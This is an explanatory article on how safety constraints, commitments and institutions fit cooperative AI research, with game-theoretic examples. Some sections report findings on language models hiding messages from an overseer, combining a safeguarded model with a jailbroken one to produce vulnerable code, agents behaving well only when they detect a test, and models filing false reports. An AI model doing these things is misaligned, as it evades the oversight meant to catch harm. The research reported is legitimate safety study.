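All the models named here are older or smaller than the strongest ones available in December 2026. The findings most likely to change with stronger models are those about what models choose to do, such as ignoring a written ban, voting against an exile law or filing false reports. It is hard to predict how they will change, because GT-HarmBench found no consistent link between a model's general ability and how often it made the socially best choice. A checking program can block a tool call whichever model makes it, but a more capable agent may be better at finding a harmful action that the program doesn't recognise.

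## Where do constraints fit in cooperative AI research agendas?

Cooperative AI is the study of how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. Its main research agendas seldom name safety constraints as a goal, but their goals include things that constraints can provide, such as credible promises, shared norms and protection against collusion.

### What the agendas ask for

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* set out a programme for the field in 2020 and led to a $15 million foundation to support it. According to the paper, agents need to understand one another, communicate, make commitments that others believe, and build institutions such as norms and laws.

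Constraints come under commitment and institutions. An agent can commit itself by accepting a penalty for breaking its word, or by giving up some of its options. An authority can also restrict everyone's options. Neither method changes what agents want, so both suit the paper's approach, which takes agents' preferences as given and leaves the alignment and control of individual machines mostly to other fields.

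*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) looks for technical and governance measures to prevent conflict between AI systems powerful enough to affect the long-run course of civilisation. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) asks how game theory changes when the players are software agents, which can read another agent's code, simulate it or meet exact copies of themselves. This second agenda includes constraints in the form of disarmament, where players take turns giving up actions.

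*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* divides failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they shouldn't. The agenda suggests constrained learning as a possible remedy for collusion but doesn't list it as one for conflict. Chatterji and Acar, by contrast, used constrained learners to make agents cooperate.

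It also reports an experiment in which constraints caused miscoordination. The researchers trained one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Each rule works well if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2.

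### Is a constraint a commitment or an institution?

A ban on defecting is a commitment if an agent's owner adopts it, and others then have to trust the owner to keep it. If an authority imposes the ban on everyone, it is an institution, and the parties have to trust the authority to enforce it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who unconditionally gives up defection offers the other player no reason to cooperate. But as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out, a player who commits to cooperating only if the other does makes cooperation the other's best choice.

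Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that makes such a commitment. It cooperates 1% of the time. Otherwise, it simulates the other player's program and copies that program's move. With the payoffs used earlier, an opponent gets 2 by always cooperating and about 1.02 by always defecting. When two copies of the program play each other, each simulation can start another, but every simulation has a 1% chance of cooperating immediately, so the simulations eventually end and both copies cooperate. The opponent still has to trust that the published program is the one that controls the agent.

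| Form of the ban | Who can lift it | Whom the other owners must trust |
|---|---|---|
| One owner removes the action from its agent | That owner | That owner |
| Owners sign a contract | The signatories together | Whoever checks for breaches and enforces the contract |
| Agents follow a norm | No single agent | Enough of the group to punish breaches |
| A platform blocks the action | The platform | The platform |

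If ten owners rely on one another's private commitments, each has to trust nine others, which makes 90 trust relationships. If a platform restricts all ten agents, each owner has to trust only the platform, which makes ten, but a careless or corrupt platform puts everyone at risk at once.

Private commitments are least credible when one side expects to grow stronger, as a comment on the Effective Altruism Foundation's edition of Clifton's agenda explains. Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year. A war now would leave each with an expected total of 80 over the next two years. If they split the income equally instead, each gets 50 this year, but next year the first state will be strong enough to push the second down to 20. The second state expects 80 from war and 70 from peace, so it attacks, even though two years of equal shares would give each state 100. The first state can't prevent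 the attack by promising to keep sharing equally, because it will soon be strong enough to break that promise. An institution could prevent the attack, but only if it remained stronger than the first state.

*Open Problems* also suggests that participants could decide what an institution should achieve and let an AI system design it. The resulting rule might work better than one written by people but be harder to explain, so owners would have to trust a rule they didn't fully understand.

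### Dispositions, skills or rules?

Designers can make agents more inclined to cooperate, make them better at cooperating, or restrict what they do. The agendas recommend some of each, so they differ mostly on how much each approach can achieve without the others.

An agent keeps its dispositions in situations that no rule covers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests changing training data to make agents less vengeful and less prone to zero-sum thinking. But it can be hard to tell which dispositions help. The agenda cites evidence that patience improves cooperation, whereas in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, agents that were more patient defected more readily.

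Conitzer and Oesterheld also show that agents can share almost all of society's goals and still produce a terrible result. In their example, a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, two agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The quality of the whole service is the lower of the two choices, and society cares only about this. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality or 2 if both chose the same.

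If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and agents have a similar incentive to go lower at every level above 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2.

An agent that drops one step below a tie loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus. If the bonus for choosing the lower quality were less than 2 (with half as much for a tie), high quality would be stable. But if the agents could change quality in steps of 0.01, any bonus above 0.02 would ruin the service. Making agents less selfish may therefore fail if even a little selfishness remains.

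A constraint can improve the result without changing the agents' goals. The table shows the equilibria in which neither agent randomises.

| Allowed qualities | Quality in equilibrium | Each agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 to 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 and 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 0 and 7 | 0 or 7 | 2 or 9 |

Allowing only 0 and 7 makes small reductions impossible, which turns the game into a kind of Stag Hunt. All these rules need ongoing enforcement, because agents would gain by undercutting each other again once the rules ended.

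Cooperative skills help agents find and negotiate deals that no designer anticipated. Owners also have a reason to want agents with these skills, since successful cooperation benefits those who take part. But the skills alone don't solve the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. As *Open Problems* notes, the players already know everything relevant, so better understanding or communication wouldn't stop them defecting. They need a commitment or an institution that changes the game.

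A rule can cover agents regardless of their goals or skills. *Multi-Agent Risks* warns that measures that depend on changing agents' objectives, or on everyone using the same learning algorithm, will probably fail when self-interested companies develop agents independently. A shared platform can avoid this problem by restricting every agent that uses it. But people may be unable to control open-source agents after release, and agents that interact across borders fall under several countries' laws.

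### Can more capable agents get around the rules?

According to *Multi-Agent Risks*, general progress in AI should reduce miscoordination but could make conflict and collusion worse. It cites arguments, including Eric Drexler's, that designers can prevent collusion fairly easily by restricting agents' communication, training data and objectives, but says few researchers have tested whether this works.

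Some of the evidence it collects suggests that safeguards on each agent may not prevent what several agents can do together. Motwani and colleagues asked language models to hide messages in ordinary text from an equally capable overseer. GPT-2 couldn't do it, but GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%. Jones and colleagues split requests for vulnerable code between Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but had strict safeguards, and a weaker Llama model whose safeguards they had bypassed. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time.

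Getting around a rule can also make the prohibited tactic less effective. Wang and Wellman studied spoofing, in which a trader places misleading orders to influence prices. Traders could disguise the tactic to get past increasingly good detectors, but the disguised version worked less well.

Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest an enforcement method that works only on software agents. If a regulator can't detect a harmful trading strategy in the real market, it can run copies of each agent in simulated markets, where the strategy is easier to see, and fine the agent real money for using it there. Suppose the strategy earns 60 in a real session and the fine is 25 per simulation. If the regulator runs three simulations for each real session, an agent that always uses the strategy earns 60 and pays 75 in fines.

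This works only if agents can't tell the simulation from the real market. An agent that can tell them apart will behave well in tests and use the strategy everywhere else. Conitzer and Oesterheld point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars reduced their emissions when their software detected a test. Agents will probably get better at spotting simulations as AI improves, so this kind of inspection may become less reliable. A direct limit on what an agent can do doesn't require the agent to mistake a simulation for the real market.

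### Does work on cooperation also help collusion and coercion?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* proposes that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to benefit society overall, though it accepts that better cooperation can harm outsiders. It argues that those who cooperate gain by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller. The paper adds that large cooperative groups have historically done better than small parasitic ones.

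In the Cournot duopoly, however, the side effect was larger, because consumers lost more from the output cap than the firms gained. The hypothesis concerns gains that everyone shares, so this result doesn't refute it. If buyers' agents also became better at cooperating, they might bargain together for a lower price. But two firms can coordinate more easily than thousands of buyers, so the same improvement might still help the firms more.

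Rules against collusion can also backfire. In the service-quality game, coarser steps made cooperation easier by preventing small reductions in quality. In a price game with the same structure, coarser steps would help sellers keep prices high. *Multi-Agent Risks* says in one place that larger minimum price steps can obstruct collusion, and in another that smaller steps may reduce it. The right step size presumably depends on the market.

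The ability to make commitments also makes threats more effective. For example, ransomware is more profitable if the criminals can guarantee they will restore a victim's files after payment. Even giving up an action can be coercive. In the game of Chicken described earlier, a player who removes its option to swerve leaves the other to choose between swerving and crashing. The other player should swerve, which gives the first player its best payoff. If both players remove the option at the same time, they crash.

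*Open Problems* replies that gains in coercive ability tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both improve, while gains in cooperative ability add up. It gives nuclear deterrence as an example. But automated deterrence can fail by accident. *Multi-Agent Risks* describes how a US missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

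The paper's suggestion to favour commitments that need everyone's consent is a stronger reply. In Chicken, each player would refuse to let the other remove the option to swerve, but both might agree to a ban on daring. The Center on Long-Term Risk supports safe Pareto improvements for a related reason, since they reduce the cost of conflict without shifting bargaining power. Requiring the players' consent doesn't protect outsiders, though, because both firms in a duopoly would agree to form a cartel.

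### Which questions has research on constraints addressed?

*Open Problems* asks for algorithms that can identify good norms and deal with agents that break them. Work on social laws and restricted games addresses both, mostly in small games that the designer understands. This work is also relevant to equilibrium selection, which Conitzer and Oesterheld call understudied. They note that standard learning algorithms have tended to settle on mutual defection even in repeated games, where cooperation can be an equilibrium. Temporarily banning some actions might lead learners to the cooperative equilibrium.

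Much less research on constraints covers how humans and machines can make and enforce norms together, how agents can renegotiate a commitment when circumstances change, or how to monitor agents without exposing private data.

Several of these gaps overlap with newer funding priorities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, published in June 2026, offers up to $1 million per project for research on large populations of agents with different owners. The table compares its four priorities with the work on constraints.

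| Priority | What research on constraints offers | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic test environments | Grid worlds, small markets and simple games | Large markets where owners can change or replace their agents |
| The science of agent networks | Equilibrium results, mostly for a few players | Predictions of how a rule's effects change as a population grows |
| Infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment | Penalties and agreements between known agents | Reliable ways to identify agents that owners can copy or replace |
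| Oversight and control | Shields, traffic laws and fines | Ways to detect harm by a group whose members each obey the rules |

Cooperation in large populations may also collapse abruptly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network punish defectors after hearing about them from others. As conditions gradually changed, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly went from everyone to no one. Constraints that cover only some agents could have a similar threshold, so a constraint that works when it covers 90% of agents might fail at 80%.
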